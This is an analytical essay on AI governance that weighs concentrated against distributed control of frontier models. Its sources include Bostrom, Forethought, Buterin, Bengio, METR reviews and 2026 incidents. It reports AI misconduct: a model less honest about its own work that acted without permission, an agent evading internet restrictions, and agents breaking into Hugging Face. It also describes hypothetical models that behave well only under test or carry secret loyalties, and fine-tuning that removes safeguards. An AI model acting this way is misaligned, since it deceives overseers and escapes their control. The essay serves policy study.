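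One of the Forethought note's authors answered that a good project could save the rest by finding a reliable way to control advanced AI and sharing it, or by producing experimental evidence of dangerous behaviour that persuades other developers and governments to act. The author expected this benefit to outweigh the added danger for the next few years, but thought the balance could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable discoveries to their competitors.

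The urn argument also equates the number of projects with the number of draws, which is only roughly right. A lone project that trains a new model every few months draws repeatedly, and ten projects that all wait for better safety methods may draw less often than one that does not wait. The danger depends on the total number of risky systems built. A binding limit on new training runs could reduce that number without closing any company. Similarly, in Gan's model, a common rule lowered the risk far more than removing a competitor did.

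The critic counted such a limit as centralization, because one authority would decide who may train which models, while Forethought used the word only for a single project that does all the training. A binding limit would concentrate authority over the rules but leave development distributed. This would satisfy much of the urn argument, provided that the authority could enforce its decisions on every developer.

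### When the least cautious developer decides

Multiple developers can cause a disaster even if they all want the same thing and none is reckless. Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that 20 developers could each release something like it. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single developer.

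Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom explains that it arises when actors share goals but judge a situation differently because they have seen different evidence or reasoned in different ways. If enough of them can act alone, even a very unwise decision becomes likely, because the most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group.

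The curse is worst for actions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. A company that wrongly puts a closed model on sale can later withdraw it, although some harm may already have occurred.

Developers could weaken the unilateralist's curse without merging. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued for a principle of conformity, under which each member of a group becomes less willing to act alone, for instance by deferring to the majority. Sharing test results would also help, because developers who see the same evidence are less likely to reach different conclusions. But if that evidence is misleading, they may all make the same mistake.

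### Room to pause

A developer with a large lead can be careful without being overtaken. In the 2017 paper, Bostrom supposes that an AI needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise complete. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first, but one only a month ahead would have to give up its lead. Safety measures might also make the AI perform worse. In Bostrom's example, they make it run a hundred times slower. A dominant developer could accept that for a while, but one with close competitors probably could not.

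This argument depends more on the size of the lead than on the number of holders. Two evenly matched companies have less room to pause than one company far ahead of nine others. By the 2026 estimates, Chinese open-weight models are four to nine months behind the frontier, so a six-month pause by every leading US developer would use up most or all of the gap. A US company that paused alone would first have to worry about its American competitors.

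OpenAI showed restraint on September 28, 2026, when it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a tradeoff between keeping a model within its instructions and preventing it from giving up too easily.

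The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often launched products and competes with Anthropic for customers. A leading company found a fault through its own tests and held a model back despite commercial pressure, which is some evidence against the strongest form of the pausing argument, that close competition makes restraint impossible.

The sacrifice was limited, though, because customers still had a recent model. OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The company also said it would turn to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

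Holding back a release also does not remove the risks of building a model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said OpenAI's standards were particularly high for models it releases to users. Many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Mint reported that, the week before, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models after an agent got around the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. That decision is more relevant to the risks of building a model.

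Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow the development of frontier models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Their appeal is consistent with Bostrom's view that a developer gives up a lot by pausing alone when rivals are close. It also suggests a benefit of having few leading developers, since three executives can discuss a slowdown more easily than three hundred. But neither the appeal nor the decision on GPT-6.1 shows that fewer developers would be more careful, because there is no comparable case with a different number of developers.

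### What fewer holders leave unsolved

Having fewer holders helps much more with some vulnerabilities than with others.

| Type | Who causes the devastation | What fewer holders would change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone malicious who has the technology | Far fewer people could start a disaster |
| 2a | A few powerful actors with an incentive to do harm | Agreement might be easier, but the incentive remains |
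| 2b | Very many people who each do a little damage | Little, if the holders sell access to everyone |
| 0 | Well-meaning people who miss a hidden danger | Little, unless the remaining holders are more careful |

Type 2a is the most awkward for advocates of concentration, because two holders are enough to produce it. The Cold War had only two superpowers, yet the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 nuclear warheads. A race between two AI companies, or between the United States and China, could have the same structure. Reducing the field to one holder would end the race, but everyone would then depend on that holder's competence and intentions.

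With type 0, the first holder to use the technology may set off the disaster, however few others there are. Bostrom thinks greater caution by that holder could help, but only if less cautious developers do not soon get the same technology. One actor's caution would do almost nothing for types 1 and 2b, and might not help much for type 2a. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 has the same limitation, since it did not bind any other developer.

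Bostrom's remedy goes far beyond limiting the number of holders. He argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, and that changing people's motives would give only partial protection. That leaves preventive policing so effective that no individual or small group can carry out an attack, and global governance strong enough to stop states from attacking or from refusing to police their own territory.

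Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software watches for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. Bostrom does not recommend building it, and warns that a world government could be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it.

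A few competing companies provide neither part of this remedy. Each can monitor its own customers, but not its rivals' customers or people who run open models on their own machines. No company can make a foreign government accept an inspection. Concentration could make both tasks easier by leaving fewer organisations to inspect and fewer parties to an agreement, but somebody would still have to inspect those organisations and enforce the agreement.

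Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence as a substitute for global governance. They expect states to sabotage any rival's AI project that seems likely to achieve dominance or escape control. A state could corrupt the project's training, attack its cooling systems or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Since every state would know this, none would expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

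Deterrence of this kind applies to states, which have data centres to lose and can weigh the consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation to stop terrorists, who are less predictable than states. They therefore treat type 1 and type 2a as separate problems, and limit the number of holders mainly to deal with type 1. Their plan also creates a risk that a state will misjudge a rival's project and start a war by attacking it. They propose inspections, remote sites for data centres and clear rules about escalation to reduce that risk.

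### Is the world vulnerable?

The case for few holders relies heavily on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which has critics. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about a draft of the paper proposing it, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making small groups more dangerous. Many people in the technology industry believed that it was, but Hanson, an economist, had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking.

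Hanson added two observations in support. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers who described the unilateralist's curse, compared the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. Lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons required large support teams.

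A defender of the hypothesis can answer that AI might do the support team's work. Lethality per dollar may also be the wrong measure for something that people can steal. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that thieves do not pay to build the weapons they take. This applies even more to AI models, which cost a great deal to train and very little to copy.

A more general answer is that past technologies may be a poor guide to those not yet discovered. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but the bomb depended on discoveries that experience with ordinary explosives did not reveal.

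Nielsen, a physicist, also imagines a planet where the danger would stay hidden for much longer. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary flames, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would probably never have seen a fire. But once they understood enough chemistry, one person with a little oxygen and an intense spark might set much of the surface alight. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a civilisation could live safely for a long time before discovering a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's term for a simple and cheap procedure for causing a catastrophe.

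This answer makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since almost nothing could count against it if a safe history does not. Nielsen concedes that it cannot be tested in the usual sense, because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop. The same is true of the opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that catastrophic capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume that the world is friendly without having seriously examined the question.

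Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, building laws and a fire service, and a pathogen is less dangerous to people whose immune systems can recognise it. Nielsen therefore regards vulnerability as a property of a whole set of technologies and institutions. For AI, this means a capability that would be dangerous to release today might be tolerable once defences improve, so the case for restricting it may be temporary.

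Hanson's other objection is that policies designed around unlikely catastrophes may go wrong. Lawyers warn against designing laws around unusual cases for the same reason. Unlikely but extreme scenarios can support less governance as well as more, and it is hard to weigh one kind against the other. Hanson also thought Bostrom had looked harder for new benefits of stronger governance than for new harms. Bostrom had acknowledged that he would say almost nothing about the downsides in the paper because they were already well known.

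Advocates of few holders can reply that they want much less than universal surveillance. Guarding weights, vetting customers and delaying open releases are ordinary precautions, and a modest chance of a type-1 danger could justify them. But the milder the restrictions, the less of the danger described by the hypothesis advocates can claim to prevent. Bostrom supports such partial measures as a first step, but insists that they cover only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

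Nielsen tries to avoid choosing between ruin and oppression by asking whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic plans while guaranteeing privacy and other freedoms. Nielsen sees plenty of room for improvement, because most existing systems operate with little outside oversight and serve whoever runs them. Nielsen calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance" but leaves the design for later work. Bostrom similarly suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and showing each only the information it needs.

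Even someone unsure whether the world is vulnerable has a reason to restrict the most dangerous models for now, because a developer can publish a private model's weights later but can never take them back once they are public. This argument is strongest for capabilities whose effects nobody yet understands, and it weakens as evidence grows that a capability is harmless or that defences can cope with it. It also assumes that those who hold a restricted technology will share it when the danger has passed, although by then they may have the power and the motive to refuse.

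## The case for many holders

A sole holder of advanced AI could refuse to give up its advantage, and nobody else would have a comparable system to force it to do so. People who want advanced AI in many hands accept that this creates more places where a disaster can start, but they argue that a dominant holder's failures are more dangerous because no one else is strong enough to correct them.

### How a sole holder can fail

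Suppose the only company with a frontier model trains a new one that is misaligned but behaves well whenever it detects a test. The company's researchers can use their earlier models to help examine it, but those are weaker and may share the fault. A rival with an equally capable, separately trained model could look for the fault by other methods and help defend other people's computers if the first model escaped.

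An honest mistake can go uncorrected in the same way. Suppose one company's tests miss a dangerous flaw one time in ten, and a second company's own methods miss it three times in ten. If their oversights are independent, both miss it only 3 percent of the time. If both rely on the same published test, the second company may catch almost nothing the first missed. Rivals can usually test only what a company sells, so they could not have bought access to the experimental OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

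Having several holders of frontier models gives thieves more targets, which may make at least one theft more likely, but it can also make a theft less harmful. If thieves take one of three comparable models, two other developers still have systems as strong as the stolen one. If they take the only such model, the only organisation able to match them is the one that just failed to keep them out. Having another comparable model matters most if the thieves use the stolen one to break into computers, which another model can help to defend, and much less if they use it to design a pathogen.

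A sole holder can also fall into the wrong hands without any theft, or a government can switch its models off.

### Who controls the holder

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that AI could remove two old limits on rulers. Despots needed officials to watch the population, and those officials could not watch everyone. Despots also needed soldiers, who sometimes refused to fire. AI can interpret surveillance data without many officials, and an army of robots would obey. OpenAI was then serving more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a five-person board, control a country.

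Critics of a single dominant AI project have compared it to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its bearer power over everyone else and corrupts even people who mean well. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others of roughly equal power, who can refuse to deal with them or expose what they do. A project that no longer needs customers, allies or voters escapes that pressure, and it also attracts people who want power for its own sake.

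The critics object to a single AI project even if its leaders stay kind, because everyone else would live at their mercy, much as a slave with a benevolent master is still a slave. A coalition of many countries would be better, but their citizens might have no real chance to consent if AI were advancing quickly. A few separate projects would ease the concern, since each would still have to deal with the others, although they might collude. Licensing one project's models to many companies would still leave a single point of control. The critics concede that a single project may still be the best option available, since high safety standards may be harder to maintain across many developers.

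Companies can try to restrain their leaders with internal rules. In 2023 the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and would not explain its reasons in detail. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers, and Altman returned. Buterin, writing just afterwards, saw this as a failure of the whole design, which had given five unaccountable people the job of protecting the world.

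Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public set out a different design. Fortune reported that month that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing that vote, which lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

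This structure protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks for profit. It also leaves outside shareholders almost powerless to correct any mistakes the founders make. The trust is a check on the founders, but the company's rules allow the trust's powers to be amended. A rival company is also a check on them, and Anthropic can't remove it by amending its own rules.

### The June 2026 suspension

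On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department and applied to foreigners in the United States as well as abroad. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

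Before the suspension, anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to partners in a programme called Glasswing, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said in a notice, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access the next day.

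Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls in this way. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the order. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the danger justified it.

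The immediate harm was probably small for most customers, because Anthropic had launched the models only days earlier and its older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) worry more about what the order means for countries without frontier developers. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. The two Surrey researchers conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

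Woodward and Rogoyski expect frontier AI to become important for cyber defence, but they describe the danger as growing rather than immediate, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security lapses. Few countries could remove the danger by training their own frontier models. The cost of the leading models rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic hardware, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

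Adding more American companies would not have solved this problem. The Commerce Department could have sent the same order to several of them at once, which makes the US government a common cause of failure for every frontier developer in the country. Foreign users would be safer with suppliers in different countries, or with model weights already on their own machines.

The order also shows an advantage of closed models. If the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards had been as serious as officials apparently feared, Anthropic could have removed the danger within hours. Nobody could have recalled an open-weight model with the same weakness. But the power to order a model withdrawn also lets officials cut off people who depend on a safe one.

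### Spreading power on purpose

OpenAI began as an attempt to prevent a few people from controlling AI. *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015) reports that its founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit with a billion dollars in initial funding, and that its backers included Elon Musk and Altman. In an interview that year, which Bostrom quotes in his 2017 paper on openness, Musk said the best defence against the misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". He reasoned that if everyone had AI's powers, no individual or small group could use them to dominate the rest.

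Bostrom agrees that openness makes capture by a small group less likely, but questions how long the openness would last. A developer could avoid many of the drawbacks of openness by publishing its research while AI is fairly harmless and stopping when it becomes dangerous. But a policy that the developer can reverse at the crucial moment is not a credible promise to share the benefits. OpenAI's early commitment to openness did not bind the company, which now keeps the weights of its strongest models private.

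Sharing algorithms might also leave power unequal. If every developer knows the same techniques, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, which usually means large companies and governments. Bostrom adds that if computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could instead take the lead by adding that idea to everyone else's published work.

Buterin's case for many holders puts defence first. Buterin calls this philosophy d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up defensive technologies more than offensive ones. In the follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains that decentralization is not enough, because where attacking is easy, many independent holders live under a constant threat of catastrophe until someone offers to protect them and stays in power permanently.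 Musk's argument does not solve this problem unless wide access to AI itself makes defence easier.

Buterin illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already stopped two earlier outbreaks, and buildings filter their air. Within a day of scientists sequencing the new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60 percent wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. With the filtered air, this means each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out within two months. No authority has to force anyone to comply, and the defences work whoever is in power.

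Covid is also Buterin's main example of central institutions creating danger. He argues that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The claim about the pandemic's origin is still disputed. The WHO's delay is a better example of a mistake that went uncorrected for years, but the WHO had no monopoly on research. Independent scientists could challenge its position, and it eventually changed it.

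For the 2023 essay, Buterin also polled social media users on whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one organisation monopolise it with a ten-year head start. The nine polls covered three platforms and three kinds of monopolist: a company, a government and an international body. A majority preferred delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. The samples were small, and Buterin's followers are unlikely to represent the public, but the results suggest that a single project would have trouble winning consent even from people interested in technology, including if an international body ran it.

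The objection Buterin found most compelling is that defences take too long to build. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may be no time to put air filters in every building or secure the world's software. He therefore considered ways to slow AI down, starting with legal liability. One proposal would hold owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone with a vulnerable computer or laboratory a reason to secure it.

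If liability were not enough, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could require weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, all the chips would stop. None of the bodies could exempt a favoured company, because the signatures would work for all the chips or none.

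Even Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralization, would accept a central switch to stop AI in an emergency. Dividing control of the switch among three bodies makes it harder for one of them to keep AI running against the others' judgement, but it also lets any one of them stop AI everywhere. That would be a new single point of failure for anyone who depends on AI. Buterin limits the damage by exempting consumer hardware.

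### The open-weights letter and outside scrutiny

The case for many holders gained powerful supporters in July 2026, when US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban and shared an open letter in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by August 3. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought that the signatories wanted to prevent restrictions on open models, and that the suspension of Fable 5 gave them good reason to worry.

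Much of Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concerns competition and American prosperity. Its safety argument is that closed models can be stolen or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, so relying on a few of them creates a few single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers can study a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In the same month, Hugging Face's staff turned to an open model after closed ones refused to analyse the attack, which supports the signatories' point.

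The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they believe prohibition is the wrong response. They ask for more computing power for researchers, public investment in shared data and testing tools, and no premature restrictions.

Many of the signatories would profit from that policy. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power. Meta and Mistral publish models, and many of the smaller signatories build products on models they did not pay to train. Bostrom described this incentive in 2017. A company may give software away, or support others who do, if that makes something it sells more valuable.

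OpenAI and Google also signed, although they sell closed models that compete with open ones. Signing commits them to less than it may seem to, because the letter does not require anyone to publish a model. Anthropic, which was not among the signatories on August 3, also has a commercial interest because it earns its money from closed models. These interests don't refute the argument, but the number of signatures adds little evidence for it.

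The argument is strongest for loss of service. A hospital with a capable open model on its own machines can keep using it whatever happens to the developer. The argument is weaker for safety, where the signatories rely on a comparison with open-source software. Programmers can read source code, find a mistake and send out a correction. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, though having them lets researchers run experiments that a closed model's owner might forbid. A developer can publish a corrected model, but people who want to cause harm can keep using the old one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the more modest claim that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

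Bostrom gives a better reason to expect outsiders to improve safety. Developers can fool themselves more easily about how safe their AI is than about how capable it is, because they get more objective feedback about capability. Outsiders may correct that optimism. They are also more likely to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on making someone else's product more powerful. But Bostrom notes that a developer can share its safety methods, risk analysis and plans without publishing its code. A closed developer can therefore allow outside scrutiny by giving selected people the access they need.

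Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, see unpublished material when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. In the report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. On its summary page (METR, 2026), METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

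METR published another review in October, this time of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Unpublished examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

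METR did this without holding a rival model, so its reviews support the case for outside scrutiny more than the case for many holders. But METR depended on Anthropic for confidential material and could not force the company to act on its findings. Competition may help explain why companies submit to such reviews. A developer that wants to look more responsible than its rivals has a reason to invite criticism, which it would lose if it had no rivals.

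### One Western project or several

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's Forethought note on merging Western AI projects contains the most systematic comparison of one developer with several. It covers racing, the concentration of power and information security.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would end competition between them, although teams within the project might still race one another. That includes useful competition, in which companies examine each other's products, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer systems because customers want them. Customers reward safety only if they can recognise it, which limits the last of these benefits. Regulation could reduce harmful racing without a merger.

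The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining all the West's computing power might give the United States a larger lead, and so more time to pause before building superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would find a pause harder to defend politically.

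Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. Competition forces companies to offer customers good models at reasonable prices, but a single project could keep its best systems for itself, leaving everyone else far less able to influence events. It would also have closer ties to the US government, since the president and other officials can pay more attention to one project than to five.

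Those changes would make a coup easier. The leaders of a single project could give their AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone while favouring one person or faction. Rival developers would have the skill and motive to look for it. If the plotters then used the best AI in the country to take power, nobody would have a comparable system to oppose them with. Forethought fears that such a regime could be permanent.

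A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to spend on security and probably more government help. It would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with a project's size, because each additional employee or building gives spies another way in. A very large project could therefore be more exposed than several smaller ones combined. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger reason to try.

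It tentatively concludes that centralization is "probably net bad", because the added concentration of power would outweigh modest benefits elsewhere. But it also says that the overall effect is very unclear, and that readers should not be very confident that centralization would be good.

Forethought lists several ways it could be wrong. The government might be able to secure one project but not several, or might fail to regulate competing companies. China might lack the chips to speed up in response. Someone might design a single project with checks that its leaders could not ignore once they had enormous power, though Forethought had seen no convincing plan. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many colleagues give. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent, and expects a merger to reduce it substantially, could reasonably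 prefer the merger.

Forethought also argues that economics doesn't make a single project inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market and both make a profit. The leader doesn't have to end up with overwhelming power either, because governments could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power.

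The note is about going from several developers to one. Its argument about power is a strong reason to have a second or third independent developer but a much weaker reason to have a hundredth, because a few capable rivals may be enough to detect a secret loyalty or resist a coup. The argument offers little support for publishing the weights of a model that could help people build weapons.

### Can many AIs keep one another in check?

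Most arguments for distribution assume that if one holder's AI gets out of control or falls into bad hands, the others can contain it. Bostrom calls this reasoning "quite problematic", even apart from the danger that some attacks may be impossible to stop.

Having many AIs does not make any of them serve people. Bostrom compares rival AIs to modern humans, who competed fiercely with one another while the other human species died out. AIs might likewise limit each other's power without protecting human interests.

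A second difficulty is that the AIs may share a fault. Developers who share code and algorithms are likely to build similar systems, so openness could produce more AIs but less variety among them. Bostrom suggests that if variety helps, a single developer might be better placed to create several AIs and keep them evenly matched. Those AIs could also share a fault, and Bostrom does not claim to know which arrangement would produce more variety.

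The AIs might also interact in ways that nobody intended. Simple trading programs helped cause the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. More sophisticated AIs might coordinate in ways people do not foresee.

Even a successful balance of power might not last. Bostrom imagines AIs that compete for human customers, as companies do now, but doubts that this competition would continue without a state strong enough to regulate them. People might instead end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, whose best hope was to ally with the winning side.

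Buterin has similar doubts, based on trying to keep Ethereum decentralized. The computers that run the network can use several programs, and the community tries to keep any one program from running more than half of the network. The leading program, Prysm, once ran more than 70 percent, and years of deliberate effort brought its share below 45 percent. Buterin concludes that markets do not produce such a balance by themselves. A balance among superintelligent AIs would be even harder to achieve, because the leading system might improve itself and pull far ahead.

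Advocates of distribution can answer that a sole holder faces most of the same problems. If developers cannot make any AI serve people, a sole holder cannot either. If they succeed only some of the time, training several AIs separately makes it more likely that at least one is sound, but also that at least one is not. The outcome then depends on whether the sound AIs can contain the others. With ten holders, the sound AIs would have to stop about 90 percent of failures to do better than a single unchecked holder.

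Advocates can concede that copies of one model provide little protection against shared faults, and ask for separately trained models instead. Customers and governments could favour suppliers that do not depend on the same underlying model, much as Ethereum's users shifted away from Prysm. A monopolist that trained several different AIs would get some of this benefit, but the same executives would choose all the designs and could give every model the same secret loyalty.

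Advocates can agree that a balance between holders needs constant maintenance. Governments already block mergers and break up monopolies, and Forethought's proposals for compulsory access would extend such regulation to AI. A sole holder's good behaviour would need maintenance too, and outsiders would have much less power to provide it. But a state strong enough to keep AI companies in balance could also seize their models or use them against its opponents. Buterin's three-signature plan is one attempt to prevent that, since no government could keep the chips running alone. The governments with the most computing power would still have to accept a switch they did not control.

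## The case for mixed arrangements and survivable failures

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compared having one Western AI project with having several, and concluded by recommending work on good versions of both. They thought the difference between a good and a bad version mattered much more than the number of projects. Other researchers have proposed centralizing one part of AI development and distributing another, or have asked how societies could survive failures wherever they start.

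Any mixed arrangement has to deal with several dangers at once. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), Bengio names three: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. A remedy for one can worsen the others. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), he warns that racing to build human-level AI before an adversary does could increase the risks of both domination and loss of control.

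### One base model, many sellers

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note proposed that a single project do all pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model gains most of its general ability by learning from a huge body of data. The project would also check the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. It could train AIs to help with its own research, but would do almost nothing else. More than five companies would then adapt the base model, build products around it and sell access.

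This would end the race to pre-train and give customers a choice of suppliers. The project would have no products of its own, which would limit its commercial power as long as it kept to that role.

If the companies receive the model's weights, each becomes a holder. If they instead adapt the model on the project's machines, the project remains the only holder and can watch what they do. It would need to watch closely, because fine-tuning can remove a model's protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service.

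Either way, a flaw from pre-training could reach every company's products. Having several sellers would protect customers if one went bankrupt, but not if a government shut down the project that supplies them all.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a related plan for "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that could develop AI together. They would pool pre-training, specialised data and the work of cleaning and labelling it. Talent is one of their strengths, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more money than they now invest. If they managed it, members would have a supplier that Washington could not switch off the way it switched off Anthropic's models in June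 2026, but the world would have one more frontier developer.

Governments could also share control of a single project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a project that several governments, including that of the United States, would sponsor and oversee. It argues that detailed designs are worth preparing now, because an event could suddenly make such a project politically possible. Shared oversight would make it harder for one government to capture the project, but the project's technical mistakes could still go uncorrected.

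### A network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio proposes spreading AI development across a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs, meaning powerful AIs that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. The laboratories would share their advances with one another but keep them from outsiders, so that attackers could not study the defences. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories and set safety standards, and the rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance.

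Bengio relies on this sharing to prevent a single point of failure. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others could oppose it with AIs at least as capable. If one of the countries became a dictatorship, the rest could still match it. A commercial laboratory, by contrast, would have a reason to keep an important discovery to itself, and might get so far ahead that nobody could correct its mistakes.

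Another reader of the Davidson and Hadshar note described the proposal as a coalition that develops several AIs at the same pace, for example by training them simultaneously on separate machines. No member would then have the newest model to itself for months.

However, laboratories that share methods can also share faults, and a spy in any one of them could learn what all of them know. Bengio wants the members to pursue different approaches independently, which would help avoid shared faults if they could share results without settling on a common design. By the earlier break-even calculation, a network of five laboratories would have to stop 80 percent of its members' failures to be safer than one unchecked laboratory, and shared faults would make that harder.

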